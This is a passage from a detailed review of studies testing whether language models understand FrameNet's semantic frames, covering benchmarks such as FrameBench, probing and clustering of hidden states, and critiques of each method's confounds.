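"He left the bank after talking with a friend" describes a man walking out of a building. "He left the bank at the age of sixty" describes a man giving up his job, and the reader has to infer the job because the sentence does not mention it. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests models on pairs like this one. A model reads two sentences with the same verb and a question in ordinary language, such as which of them describe Noah quitting his job. It can choose the first sentence, the second, both or neither. Exactly one sentence is always right, but the model is not told this, so guessing would score 25%. The questions do not include FrameNet's labels.

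To make the English items, Yano and Sasano took 800 pairs of frames that share a verb in FrameNet. For each pair, they gave GPT-5 the definitions, main roles and example sentences of both frames and had it write the question and the sentences. Each item has a base pair of sentences, worded as similarly as GPT-5 could make them, and an extended pair without that restriction. Three native speakers then answered the questions and rated how natural the sentences were. Yano and Sasano kept an item if at least two of the three gave the intended answer and at least two found the sentences natural, which left 599 items. A Japanese version has 500 items, and one of the two researchers reworded some of them by hand.

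Every model answered five differently worded prompts, with the sentences in both orders. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.3% right and GPT-5 got 99.1%, compared with 96.3% for the annotators. Two models with public weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, both reached 98.6%. In Japanese, Gemma 4 31B scored highest at 99.1%, compared with 94.9% for people.

Smaller models depend heavily on reasoning, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning, accuracy in English rose from 48.5% to 80.3% for Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion parameters, and from 81.1% to 95.5% for Qwen3.5-4B. But the smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 33.3%. Irrelevant details such as sentence order also affect small models' answers. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B was right 90.8% of the time when the correct sentence came first and 71.4% when it came second.

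The gap between English and Japanese is small for the best models but not for weaker ones. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 85.8% in English to 72.9% in Japanese. Qwen3 Swallow 8B, a version of Qwen3 with more training on Japanese, beat the ordinary Qwen3-8B on a test of facts about Japan (46.9% against 40.1%) but scored 84.0% on the Japanese FrameBench, one point lower than the ordinary model. Knowing more facts about a country does not seem to make a model better at telling apart the frames of a verb.

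The comparison between models and people is less clear than it looks from the scores. Yano and Sasano warn that the human score is probably too high, because it comes from the same annotators whose answers decided which items were kept. An answer also counts as correct only if it matches the one GPT-5 intended. On 111 of the 599 English items, one of the three annotators disagreed with the intended answer for at least one pair. Some of those annotators will have been careless, but others may have had a defensible reading, and a model's lead over people comes only from these items.

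GPT-5 also took a test that it had written itself, so Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write another 100 English items, which no human checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on these and GPT-5 scored 97.9%, while the ranking of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.986). A model seems to gain about a percentage point from writing the items, which is enough to reorder the top two but cannot explain the high scores of Gemma and Qwen. Sentences written by any language model may still contrast the two frames more plainly than newspaper sentences would.

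### When the wrong answer is reasonable

Like people, every model did worse on the English base pairs than on the extended ones, so similar wording makes the frames harder to tell apart. Strong models almost never chose only the wrong sentence. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning made mistakes in 1.4% of cases, mostly by choosing both sentences.

Two of the hardest items suggest why. In one, the question is in which sentences the speaker gets hurt:

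- "Rounding the corner too fast, I grazed the wall with my knee."
- "Rounding the corner too fast, I grazed my knee on the wall."

FrameNet labels the first sentence Impact and the second Body_injury, so only the second counts as correct. The largest Gemma and Qwen models chose both. In the other item, the models had to identify which sentences describe someone carrying out a ceremonial rite. The intended answer is the sentence in which people christen a boat "with a bottle of champagne at the pier", not the one in which they christen it "the Sea Breeze at the pier". Again the largest models chose both. Of the eight models, only the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, gave the intended answer, and its overall score is not far above chance.

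Yano and Sasano take these items as evidence that strong models can miss fine distinctions between frames. But a person who runs into a wall knee first has probably been hurt, and people who name a boat at a pier are probably holding a ceremony. In Fillmore's terms, the verb evokes the Impact frame, and the reader invokes injury from general knowledge. The encyclopaedic view draws no sharp line between word meaning and general knowledge, so on that view choosing both sentences is a reasonable answer, even though a model that uses its general knowledge this way will lose points.

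By contrast, all eight models distinguished playing Romeo and Juliet from playing tennis, where a single word identifies the frame and topical association would be enough. Topical association would help less with "I lost the guards in the crowd" and "I lost my wallet in the crowd", where the question is who someone is trying to follow. The smallest models failed on this item, while the three larger Qwen models and the two larger Gemma models got it right.

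### Why naming the frame is harder

Yano and Sasano also had the models name frames directly. After three worked examples, a model read a sentence from FrameNet and chose between two candidate frames, with their definitions, and the option that neither fits. These are the English scores on both tests, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning | FrameBench | Naming the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 99.3 | 82.5 |
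| GPT-5 | yes | 99.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 98.6 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | yes | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | no | 68.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | no | 48.5 | 53.3 |

Among the weak models, those that understand more also name frames better. But between Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rate on FrameBench falls from 4.5% to 0.7%, while the naming score rises by only 1.5 points. Something other than poor understanding therefore appears to keep the strong models' naming scores in the low eighties, most likely FrameNet's fine-grained labels.

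However, the tests also differ in how their sentences were chosen and presented. GPT-5 wrote the FrameBench sentences to bring out a contrast, and people removed the unclear ones. The sentences for naming came from FrameNet without such a filter, and the model saw them one at a time. Yano and Sasano report no human score for naming, so it is unknown how far 84% is from a careful reader's score. Having people and models name the frames in FrameBench's sentences would remove much of this uncertainty.

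Chundru, Poddar and colleagues (2025) studied the naming of frames in detail in *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?*. In one example, a charity "served 346 children and 125 families", and the model has to choose Assistance over Capacity, the frame for a dish that serves four. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with no special training for the task, chose correctly in 80.0% to 83.5% of cases in the current edition of FrameNet, depending on the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) the base version of the same model on FrameNet's annotated sentences. It reached 91.9% accuracy, close to the 92.6% of the best earlier system.

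Such accuracies are inflated because FrameNet lists only one frame for many words. The system that reached 92.6% overall scored 85.0% on words with more than one frame.

Chundru and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's 538 errors with the 519 made by FIDO, a 2021 system that matches words to definitions. The two systems had 320 errors in common and chose the same wrong frame in 296 of them. The accuracy figure implies a test of about 6,600 cases, in which unrelated errors would coincide only about 42 times. Some of the shared errors concern very fine distinctions. When Syria tries to "extract" uranium from rock, the candidates are Removing and Mining, and few readers would say that a person who hesitates between them has failed to understand the sentence. When Syria and the European Union reach "agreement" on a clause, the candidates include making an agreement, being in agreement on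 an action, being in agreement on an opinion, and a legal document. Both systems also learned from the same annotations, which may explain some of the shared errors.

In another experiment, Chundru and colleagues gave models only the name of each frame and had them write its definition. They then replaced FrameNet's definitions with these and hid the names. Llama chose the right frame in 80.0% of cases with GPT-4o's definitions, against 78.4% with FrameNet's own. Chundru and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised frames. But names such as Body_injury are ordinary English, so much of a frame's meaning could be guessed from its name. FrameNet has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may include text about it.

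Results were much worse when the model had to choose the frame that best represents the typical use of each of 938 physical objects. Llama got 25.6% right without fine-tuning and 49.6% with it. A model that can write a recipe presumably has information about what a saucepan is for, so many of the errors may come from difficulty matching that information to FrameNet's categories.

In 2024 Guo and colleagues proposed NutFrame, which tests whether models can build frame structures themselves, a different task from choosing among frames. According to Yano and Sasano, this was difficult for the models of the time, and models often fail to follow a required output format, which makes such tests hard to score. Later work has tried to recover frames from hidden states instead. Researchers are also evaluating models as assistants to FrameNet's annotators, as in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted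 Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025). A dispute over Removing and Mining matters more in annotation than it does to an ordinary reader.

### Finding who did what

A model that has a frame should also be able to identify which words fill its roles. In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025) gave models a sentence, the frame that one of its words evokes, and descriptions of the frame's roles. In "Your contribution to Goodwill will mean more than you may know", the word "contribution" evokes a frame for giving, "Your" fills the Donor role, and "to Goodwill" fills the Recipient role. An answer counts as correct only if both the role and the exact words match.

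They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o, given a few worked examples for each frame, had an F1 of 0.592 (precision 0.550, recall 0.642). Qwen 2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.498 with the same kind of prompt and 0.794 after fine-tuning on FrameNet. The best earlier system trained on the same sentences had scored 0.755.

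GPT-4o-mini scored 0.342 when it had to mark the roles with tags inside the sentence, and 0.471 when it listed them in JSON, a common format for structured data. The sentences and roles were the same, so the gap came from the output format and not from a worse grasp of who gave what to whom. Scoring by exact match also gives no credit to a model that answers "Goodwill" instead of "to Goodwill". These scores therefore underestimate what the models know about participants.

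Fine-tuning may have taught the models little more than FrameNet's conventions. Devasier and colleagues trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on different amounts of data. It scored 0.451 with worked examples alone, 0.688 after training on a tenth of the annotations, and 0.785 after training on all of them. From a few hundred sentences, a model is unlikely to learn what giving and receiving are, though it can learn where annotators draw phrase boundaries.

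The results on new material are harder to explain away. Phi-4's score fell from 0.785 to 0.708 on frames absent from the training data, and to 0.515 on roles absent from it. Devasier and colleagues suggest that the model had learned about roles that recur in many frames and could use them in a new frame. This is closer to Fillmore's universal roles of 1968 than to his later view that someone who understands the situation should recognise a role from its description, even if its name is unfamiliar. However, rare roles may be harder, and FrameNet's descriptions of them may be less clear.

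One of their experiments does support the link between a frame and its roles. They fine-tuned Phi-4 to look for the roles of every candidate frame in a sentence, then picked a frame whose roles it had found. On words with several possible frames, this method was right 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best earlier system, so finding participants who fit is evidently a good way to identify the frame.

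### What a model gains from being taught FrameNet

If a model already has frames, training it on frames should add little. Rai, Croce and Basili (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Injecting Frame Semantics into Large Language Models via Prompt-Based Fine-Tuning*, although they set out to improve models. They turned FrameNet's entries for 60 frames into questions and answers, such as whether Recipient and Theme are roles in the Supply frame. They trained two small LLaMA models on 50 of the frames and kept the other ten for testing.

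Suppose LLaMA knew nothing of the kind beforehand. Facts about supplying should then do little for questions about releasing, one of the ten frames they kept back. If LLaMA already had the knowledge and lacked only FrameNet's vocabulary and the expected style of answer, it should improve about as much on frames it had not studied. The results for the larger model, with eight billion parameters, were:

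| Task | 50 studied frames | 10 new frames |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (F1) | 0.55 to 0.93 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Multiple choice (F1) | 0.27 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| Free answers (similarity to FrameNet's text) | 0.64 to 0.87 | 0.63 to 0.73 |

On yes-or-no questions, the gain was almost as large for the new frames (35 points against 38), which fits a model that mostly lacked the vocabulary. The gain in free answers was less than half as large, as expected if those answers depend on FrameNet's particular wording. But topical association could also explain the yes-or-no results, because Rai and colleagues drew the false statements from unrelated frames. A model could reject a cooking role in a motion frame because the topics differ, without representing either frame.

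The trained model also got better at labelling roles in sentences, although its training included no labelled sentences. Its F1 for naming the right roles, regardless of which words it assigned to them, rose from 0.14 to 0.60. In "Has China provided Iran with decontamination materials?", it labelled Iran a Location before training and the Recipient afterwards. All the frames in this test came from the 50 it was trained on. Training another copy on the same questions, with the roles shuffled among the frames, would be a useful control. If that copy improved as much, the gain would come from practice with the format.

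In a follow-up, *Frame-Semantic Knowledge Injection for Event-Level Inference in LLMs*, Rai, Croce and Basili (2026) extended the training to all of FrameNet, with more than 491,000 questions and answers. They then tested the model on ordinary inference, where it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Martha died" follows from "John drowned Martha" because killing causes death. On sentences from SNLI, a standard collection, accuracy rose only from 60% to 62% without worked examples and from 73% to 77% with them. Its F1 score for naming frames rose much more, from 0.66 to 0.81.

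Rai and colleagues report a far larger gain on CONFER, a set of 2,300 items about conditionals and presuppositions, where accuracy with worked examples rose from 39% to 75%. The comparison is doubtful. The 39% comes from an earlier paper by other researchers, whose prompt had ten examples, while Rai and colleagues used seven. On a subset of 917 items, they report 71% for the original model and 75% for the trained one. If the 39% were also correct, the original model would have got fewer than one in five of the remaining items right, which is worse than guessing among three answers.

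Excluding that figure, the lessons helped a great deal with FrameNet's terms and a little with drawing conclusions. We would expect roughly this result if the model already had most of the relevant knowledge, but also if it learned the FrameNet facts and then failed to use them in inference. Rai and colleagues did not test which parts of the training made the difference.

### From correct answers to hidden states

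Chundru and colleagues write that language models "encode" frame-semantic knowledge, but they looked only at the models' answers, and very different internal arrangements can produce the same answers. One model might store separate associations for each verb, so that "left" with an age means quitting and "left" with a conversation means walking out. Another might have a single frame for employment, with an employee, an employer and a job, which "left", "resign" and "retire" all evoke. Both would answer correctly about what happened at the bank, and both could score 99% on FrameBench, since each item concerns only one verb.

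Questions about invented words can rule out some explanations of a model's answers. If a prompt defines "to dorb" as leaving a job to set up a rival firm, the model has no stored associations with "dorb" to draw on. To infer that the dorber's old employer now has a competitor, it must combine the definition with general knowledge about jobs and firms. Its answer still doesn't show whether it represents the employer in the hidden state for "dorbed", in those of later words, or only when that information is needed.

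Reasoning makes it harder to infer from a model's answers what its hidden states contain. With left-only attention, text the model writes later cannot change the hidden states of the words in the prompt. Given the same prompt, Qwen3.5-2B therefore has the same hidden states for "He left the bank at the age of sixty" whether or not it then reasons, yet its FrameBench score differs by almost 32 points between the two modes. A wrong answer without reasoning does not prove that the hidden state for "left" lacked the information that the man had a job to leave. A right answer with reasoning does not prove that the information was there either, because the model may have worked it out only in its later text.

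## Probes and clustering: reading frames out of hidden states

Probes and clustering work on hidden states, so they can find information that a model encodes but does not express in FrameNet's terms in its output. Researchers have used them to look for participant roles, the frames that verbs evoke and, much less often, relations between frames. These researchers have found plenty of information about roles and frames, though a verb's identity, its grammar or the topic of the sentence could account for much of it.

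### One model, three sets of roles

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) asked whether the choice of linguistic theory changes what a probe finds. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT is a masked model, which learns by filling in missing words, and its attention draws on words to the left and right. Its hidden state for "bought" can therefore contain information about what Carla bought.

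Linguists label roles in several ways. In "Carla bought the computer", Carla is a Buyer in FrameNet. She is an Agent in VerbNet, which groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour and has about 30 general roles. In PropBank, the scheme closest to grammar, each verb's participants are numbered, and Carla is Arg0. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English sentences labelled under all three schemes, and did the same for German, so that only the labels differed within each language.

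Their probe received the hidden states of the verb and of one participant and had to name the participant's role. It could draw on every layer at once, through a weighted sum:

combined state = γ (w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ)

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, h₁ to hₘ are its hidden states at layers 1 to m, the weights w add up to 1, and γ scales the total. The probe learned the weights, so a large weight marks a layer that was useful for the probe's task. The verb and the participant had separate weights.

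| Scheme | Roles (English) | Accuracy (English) | Roles (German) | Accuracy (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

Kuznetsov and Gurevych put the lower German scores down to a lack of training data (5,500 labelled participants against 23,900).

They were more interested in how much weight each probe gave to each layer. For the participant, all three English probes gave more weight to the same layers as a probe for grammatical relations such as "subject". For the verb, the PropBank probe also relied on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower ones, where the token's identity is easy to read off. A researcher with only PropBank labels would have concluded that the verb's contribution to roles is grammatical, while one with only FrameNet labels would have concluded that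 it is lexical.

German PropBank uses the same kind of role labels as English PropBank, but its probe behaved like the FrameNet one. Its labels come from a corpus that annotators had first labelled with FrameNet's frames, so Arg0 has a consistent meaning within each frame. A probe's result therefore depends on what information is needed to predict its labels. To output "Buyer" rather than "Arg0", for example, a probe needs information about the kind of event the sentence describes.

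Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that the lower layers encode verb senses. But a probe that can identify the verb as "bought" and Carla as its subject can learn to answer "Buyer" from that combination, even if the model has no frame for buying. Kuznetsov and Gurevych kept the probe small to limit such memorising, but they report neither a control task nor a score on verbs missing from the training data. Without these, the 92% score for FrameNet is only weak evidence that the model represents frames.

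### Neurons that follow a role

FrameNet divides a frame's roles into core and non-core. In "Peter praised his colleague repeatedly", Peter and the colleague fill core roles, because praise requires a giver and a recipient. "Repeatedly" fills a non-core role that suits almost any event. Linguists call the two kinds arguments and adjuncts. Nikolaev and Padó looked for this distinction in multilingual BERT in *The argument–adjunct distinction in BERT* (2023).

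They first fine-tuned the model to choose among 50 frames, without showing it any role labels. Then they took the hidden state of the word that evokes the frame and, for each role, found which of its 768 numbers, or neurons, correlated best with the role's presence in the sentence. Frequent core roles had correlations of 0.4 and above, while no non-core role exceeded 0.3. Without fine-tuning the pattern was the same but weaker, with core roles approaching 0.3 and non-core roles rarely reaching 0.1. The model fine-tuned on English gave similar results on Korean sentences. A role's frequency mattered most, though even very frequent non-core roles had no neuron that correlated strongly with them.

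These correlations show whether a sentence contains a role, but not which word fills it. Some core roles also occur in little more than one frame, as Nikolaev and Padó point out. A neuron that responded to any talk of praise and blame would then correlate with the role of the person praised, even if it didn't identify who was praised. The role filled by "repeatedly" isn't tied to any topic, so topical association would predict the same gap between core and non-core roles. Comparing sentences from a single frame, with and without a given role, would remove this confound.

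A single neuron can carry a lot of information about a text's topic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025), a probe for moral frames in politics distinguished two kinds of text with an F1 of around 80%, using the activation of one neuron out of 4,096.

### Asking a frozen model who did what

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models learn semantic roles from predicting text alone. They trained four small left-to-right models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The largest had 57 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, tiny by current standards.

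The test was QA-SRL, which replaces role labels with ordinary questions. For the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?", and the answer is "the dog". The model's input is the question, a separator and then the sentence, so the hidden state of each word in the sentence can reflect the question. A linear probe scores each token as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

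Griffiths and Musolesi compared three versions of each model. In one, the layers had random weights. In the next, the layers kept the weights they had learned from Wikipedia, and training on the questions could not change them. In the last, training could change everything. To express how much of the possible gain was already there before training on questions, they used

E = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

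For the largest model, this is (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47.

| Parameters in the layers | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers (F1, %) | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen layers (F1, %) | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full fine-tuning (F1, %) | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The frozen models improve with size, but fully fine-tuned models improve faster, so the gap between them widens from about 8 points to 21.

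Training also adjusted the tokens' initial vectors in the otherwise frozen models, because their earlier training had not included the separator in that role. When Griffiths and Musolesi allowed only the separator's vector to change, the largest model's lead over random layers shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6. The second largest kept a lead of 2.7 points, and the two smallest had no reliable lead.

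Griffiths and Musolesi reply that a token's initial vector is the same wherever the token appears, so adjusting it cannot by itself distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog", and the frozen layers must contribute to the distinction. They are right, but the layers might supply only word order and phrase boundaries. The questions also give hints. The answer to a "where" question is a place, and if the sentence mentions only one, a model can find it without any information about roles. The random layers show how much the trainable parts can achieve by themselves, but they do not control for such hints, and the paper gives no separate score for unseen verbs or for sentences in which the same words swap roles. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about general roles such as Agent, which are closer to Fillmore's 1968 list than to his frames.

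The layer where the information is easiest to read varies between models. Single-layer probes did best at layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small and layer 17 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. In three Pythia models, the best layer was between 17% and 42% of the way up.

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons that respond to particular roles, disabled them and fine-tuned the damaged models. Disabling the Agent neurons lowered F1 on questions about Agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. They interpret this to mean that Agent neurons are useful in small models but interfere in larger ones.

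The evidence for this reversal is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the undamaged models had an overall F1 of only 2.2% to 7.6% on the examples used for this experiment, so they could barely do the task. A repetition on GPT-2 and Pythia, with five runs each and no retraining, is more convincing. Disabling the Agent neurons lowered performance by 9.4 points in the small GPT-2 and 0.8 in the medium one. In Pythia, the drop shrank from 8.3 points in the smallest model to no measurable drop in the largest. Disabling random neurons made almost no difference. The effect seems to fade as models grow, perhaps because the information spreads over more neurons, but these results do not show that it reverses.

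### Sorting the uses of one verb

Clustering looks for whole frames rather than roles, and it can do so without training on labels. Yamada, Sasano and Takeda (2021), in *Verb Sense Clustering using Contextualized Word Representations for Semantic Frame Induction*, applied it to verbs that evoke more than one frame. In "This study is supported by the fund", the verb evokes the Supporting frame, and in "Our results support the hypothesis" it evokes the Evidence frame. Their method has three steps:

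1. Run FrameNet's example sentences for the verb through a model and take the verb's hidden state at one layer.
2. Have a clustering algorithm divide these vectors into as many groups as the verb has frames, without seeing the labels.
3. Match the groups to the frames in the way that gives the most agreement, and count the share of sentences that agree.

Most of a verb's sentences usually share one frame, so putting them all in one group gives 57.8% on average. The larger version of BERT reached 76.9%, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more training data, reached 76.7%. GPT-2 reached 66.6%. Yamada and colleagues attribute its lower score to the fact that it processes text in only one direction. In the example above, GPT-2 computes the hidden state for "support" without any information from "hypothesis", which comes later in the sentence.

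Because every sentence in this design contains the same verb, knowing which verb it is doesn't help, whereas it could in Kuznetsov and Gurevych's experiment. FrameNet's distinctions were clearest at layer 21 of 24 in the larger BERT and layer 10 of 12 in RoBERTa, but Kuznetsov and Gurevych's FrameNet probe used information about the verb from low layers. The two results are compatible if a verb's identity is available from the start and its frame becomes clear only in later layers, as information from the context is added. With PropBank's labels, the best layers were 15 in BERT and 6 in RoBERTa, so the best layer also depends on the choice of theory.

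Topic could still explain the result, because "funds" and "hypotheses" tend to appear in different kinds of text. A useful baseline would cluster the sentences by the fixed vectors of the words around the verb, but Yamada and colleagues do not include this baseline.

They also tried to estimate the number of frames from the vectors. For FrameNet, the estimate was right for 51.7% of verbs. Always answering "one" would have scored 50%, because half the verbs in the test had exactly one frame. For PropBank, the estimate was right for 60.8%. The hidden states may separate a verb's frames fairly well once the algorithm is given the number of frames, but FrameNet's divisions do not appear as obvious gaps between groups of vectors.

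### Grouping different verbs

A frame should also bring different verbs together, as the Evidence frame does with "support", "prove" and "demonstrate". Frame induction, the task of recovering such groups automatically, puts the uses of all verbs in one pool and clusters them. The usual score, B-cubed, looks at each sentence in turn:

precision = share of the sentence's cluster that evokes its frame

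recall = share of the sentences evoking its frame that are in its cluster

The final score averages precision and recall over all sentences, then combines the two averages as in F1. Suppose "bake", "boil" and "buy" are in one cluster and "purchase" is in another, with one sentence for each verb. Precision is 2/3 for "bake" and "boil", 1/3 for "buy" and 1 for "purchase", which averages 0.67. Recall is 1 for "bake" and "boil" and 1/2 for "buy" and "purchase", which averages 0.75. The final score is 0.71.

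Early methods used masked models. In Yano, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *FrameEOL*, the main comparison is with two such methods by Yamada, Sasano and Takeda. The first, from 2021, uses the verb's ordinary vector together with one that the model computes while the verb is hidden, which reflects only the context. It also clusters in two steps, first within each verb and then across verbs, so that the uses of one verb do not scatter over too many clusters. The second, from 2023, adds metric learning, which further trains the model on sets of three sentences by minimising

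loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m, 0)

where D is the distance between two vectors, a and p evoke the same frame, n evokes a different one, and m is a margin. If a is 0.4 from p and 0.6 from n, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.3. Training then pulls a and p together and pushes n away until n is farther from a by at least the margin.

FrameEOL extends the approach to left-to-right models. Yano and colleagues prompt the model with an unfinished sentence, such as: The FrameNet frame evoked by "sold" in "Sally sold the computer" is. They take the final-layer hidden state of the last word, "is", where the model is about to predict the name of a frame. By then it has read the whole example sentence, which avoids GPT-2's problem. They can also put worked examples in front of the prompt, each ending in the right frame name, or apply metric learning. The table gives the scores in per cent, first for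 clustering in one step and then for clustering in two:

| Model | No training or examples | 20 examples | Metric learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 31.7 / 57.6 | not tested | 67.9 / 69.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 / 45.4 | 59.7 / 59.2 | 71.9 / 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 / 46.0 | 58.3 / 56.7 | 70.8 / 70.9 |

Twenty examples raise Gemma's one-step score by almost 44 points without changing its weights, and five examples give a score nearly as high (58.6). The model evidently has the information it needs to tell many frames apart, and mainly needs to be shown what kind of label to produce. This fits the behavioural results, where a little training on FrameNet's conventions helped a lot.

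Still, the hidden state of "is" comes from a model prompted to name a frame, so reading it is like reading the model's answer just before the model writes it. A good score means that the model can identify the frame when prompted, but it might not do so when it processes "sold" in a novel.

Yano and colleagues tested on new material more carefully than most. They kept all sentences with a given verb in the same third of the data, so metric learning never used the test verbs. On average, 135 of the 434 frames in a test set were missing from the training set. In Japanese, 111 of 137 were missing, and the best model with metric learning still scored 61.3%. Training on some frames therefore seems to help with others, although these scores combine frames from the training set with frames missing from it.

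To check whether the models relied on FrameNet entries in their training data, Yano and colleagues removed the word "FrameNet" from the prompt. Without examples or training, Llama's one-step score fell from 28.4% to 8.8%, and its two-step score from 46.0% to 35.9%. With 20 examples, Llama's score fell from 58.3% to 58.2% and Gemma's from 59.7% to 59.6%. With metric learning, the one-step scores fell by less than a percentage point.

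They take this to rule out leaked knowledge of FrameNet as the explanation for the high scores, but the test seems too weak for that. The worked examples apparently still ended in names such as Text_creation and Change_posture, which could prompt a model to use its knowledge of FrameNet as well as the word "FrameNet" does. Metric learning trains a model on FrameNet's groupings, using over 27,000 sentences. Replacing the frame names with arbitrary codes and using sentences written after the model's training would test for leakage more directly.

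None of this rules out topical association either, which could produce many of the right clusters. When Nikolaev and Padó hid the evoking word, their fine-tuned model still chose the right frame out of 50 for 55% of English sentences, compared with 15% for always choosing the most common frame. Some of the information in the remaining context is grammatical, but much of it is likely topical. A fairer test would score only frames that share a topic, such as cooking and eating.

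### Relations between frames

FrameNet connects its frames by eight types of relation, and *Debugging Frame Semantic Role Labeling* (2019) explains several of them. The Perspective_on relation links both Commerce_buy and Commerce_sell to a neutral frame for the transfer of goods. The Using relation links a frame to another frame that part of its scene refers to. For instance, the frame for expressing a judgement uses the frames for judging and for making a statement.

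Yamada and colleagues provide indirect evidence that hidden states reflect such links between frames. The verb "fire" can evoke dismissing an employee, shooting a bullet or using a gun, and FrameNet connects the last two frames through its Using relation. In the larger BERT, dismissals formed a separate cluster, but examples of the other two frames were mixed together. Yamada and colleagues then compared verbs that evoke two frames. The two frames were directly related for 34 verbs and not for the other 62. BERT matched FrameNet's labels 71.3% of the time for the related frames and 82.6% for the unrelated ones. A baseline that put all of a verb's examples in one group scored almost the same on both sets (60.4% and 61.3%).

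Related frames are therefore harder to separate. Shared structure would explain this, but so would shared topic, because bullets and guns appear in the same texts. Distances also cannot show which of two related frames inherits from the other.

Older work suggests that topic alone can predict relations between frames fairly well. *Retrofitting Distributional Embeddings to Knowledge Graphs with Functional Relations* (2017) used Word2Vec's fixed vectors to predict links in FrameNet. Adjusting the vectors to fit FrameNet's network improved the predictions, but even the original vectors scored 87.6 for Inheritance and 89.6 for Perspective_on. Word2Vec ignores word order, so a model can predict that two frames are related without representing frames in the theory's sense.

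The nearest recent test uses questions instead of hidden states. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Black-box Language Models with Knowledge Probing Systems*, used a program to find frames and roles in Chinese texts and turned the results into multiple-choice questions, some about how two frames are related. In one dialogue, a woman plans to go to Japan by boat, and the correct inference is that the purpose of the motion is travel. Across all question types, the best model, ERNIE 4.0, answered 65.0% correctly on dialogues, and Llama 3 8B answered 38.4% correctly, hardly better than guessing. Graduate students averaged 92.4%.

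Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models have serious difficulty with the knowledge behind a text. However, the models they tested are all from 2024 or earlier, and the questions use FrameNet's terms, which made the behavioural tests harder too. The study also cannot show whether the relations are present in hidden states.

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that probed hidden states for FrameNet's frame-to-frame relations, though the tools to do so exist. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026), for example, describes a method for testing whether a linear probe can recover relations rather than properties of single words. To test for inheritance, a probe would take vectors for two related frames and predict which frame is more general. The test pairs should contain only frames absent from the training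 data. Verbs for general frames are probably more common than verbs for specific ones, so the verbs in each pair would also need similar frequencies. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by picking the more common word.

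## Controlled comparisons: the same words in different roles and contexts

Probing studies usually use sentences that differ in verb, grammar and topic all at once, so any of these can explain a high score. Controlled comparisons change one thing in a sentence and measure how the hidden states move. Researchers have swapped the participants of an event, changed the construction around a noun, and put familiar words into sequences unrelated to their usual meanings. The hidden states changed each time, but word order or simple mixing with nearby words could explain several of these changes.

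### The lawyer and the author

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large language Models know who did what to whom?*, started from 94 short sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly have saved the other. They wrote four variants of each:

| Variant | Who saves whom | Grammar | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | near-synonyms |
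| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive | same, plus "was" and "by" |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | passive | near-synonyms |

The two middle rows matter most. If who did what to whom strongly influences a model's hidden states, the passive sentence should be closer to the original than the reversed one is.

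The 2024 paper gives results for BERT and the smallest GPT-2. A longer version, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, adds Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Persimmon (eight billion). Denning and colleagues left out models with further training on human feedback because they wanted to study what models learn from word prediction alone. They represented each sentence by one vector, which was the hidden state of the full stop in the three left-to-right models and of a marker before the first word in BERT. They standardised each dimension of the vectors so that a few large values could not dominate, and compared sentences by cosine similarity.

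In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one. The effect was consistent across sentences. The researchers estimated how often a new set of sentences would show it, with these 95% intervals:

| Model | Share of sentence sets in which the reversed sentence is closer |
|---|---|
| BERT | 95% to 100% |
| GPT-2 | 88% to 98% |
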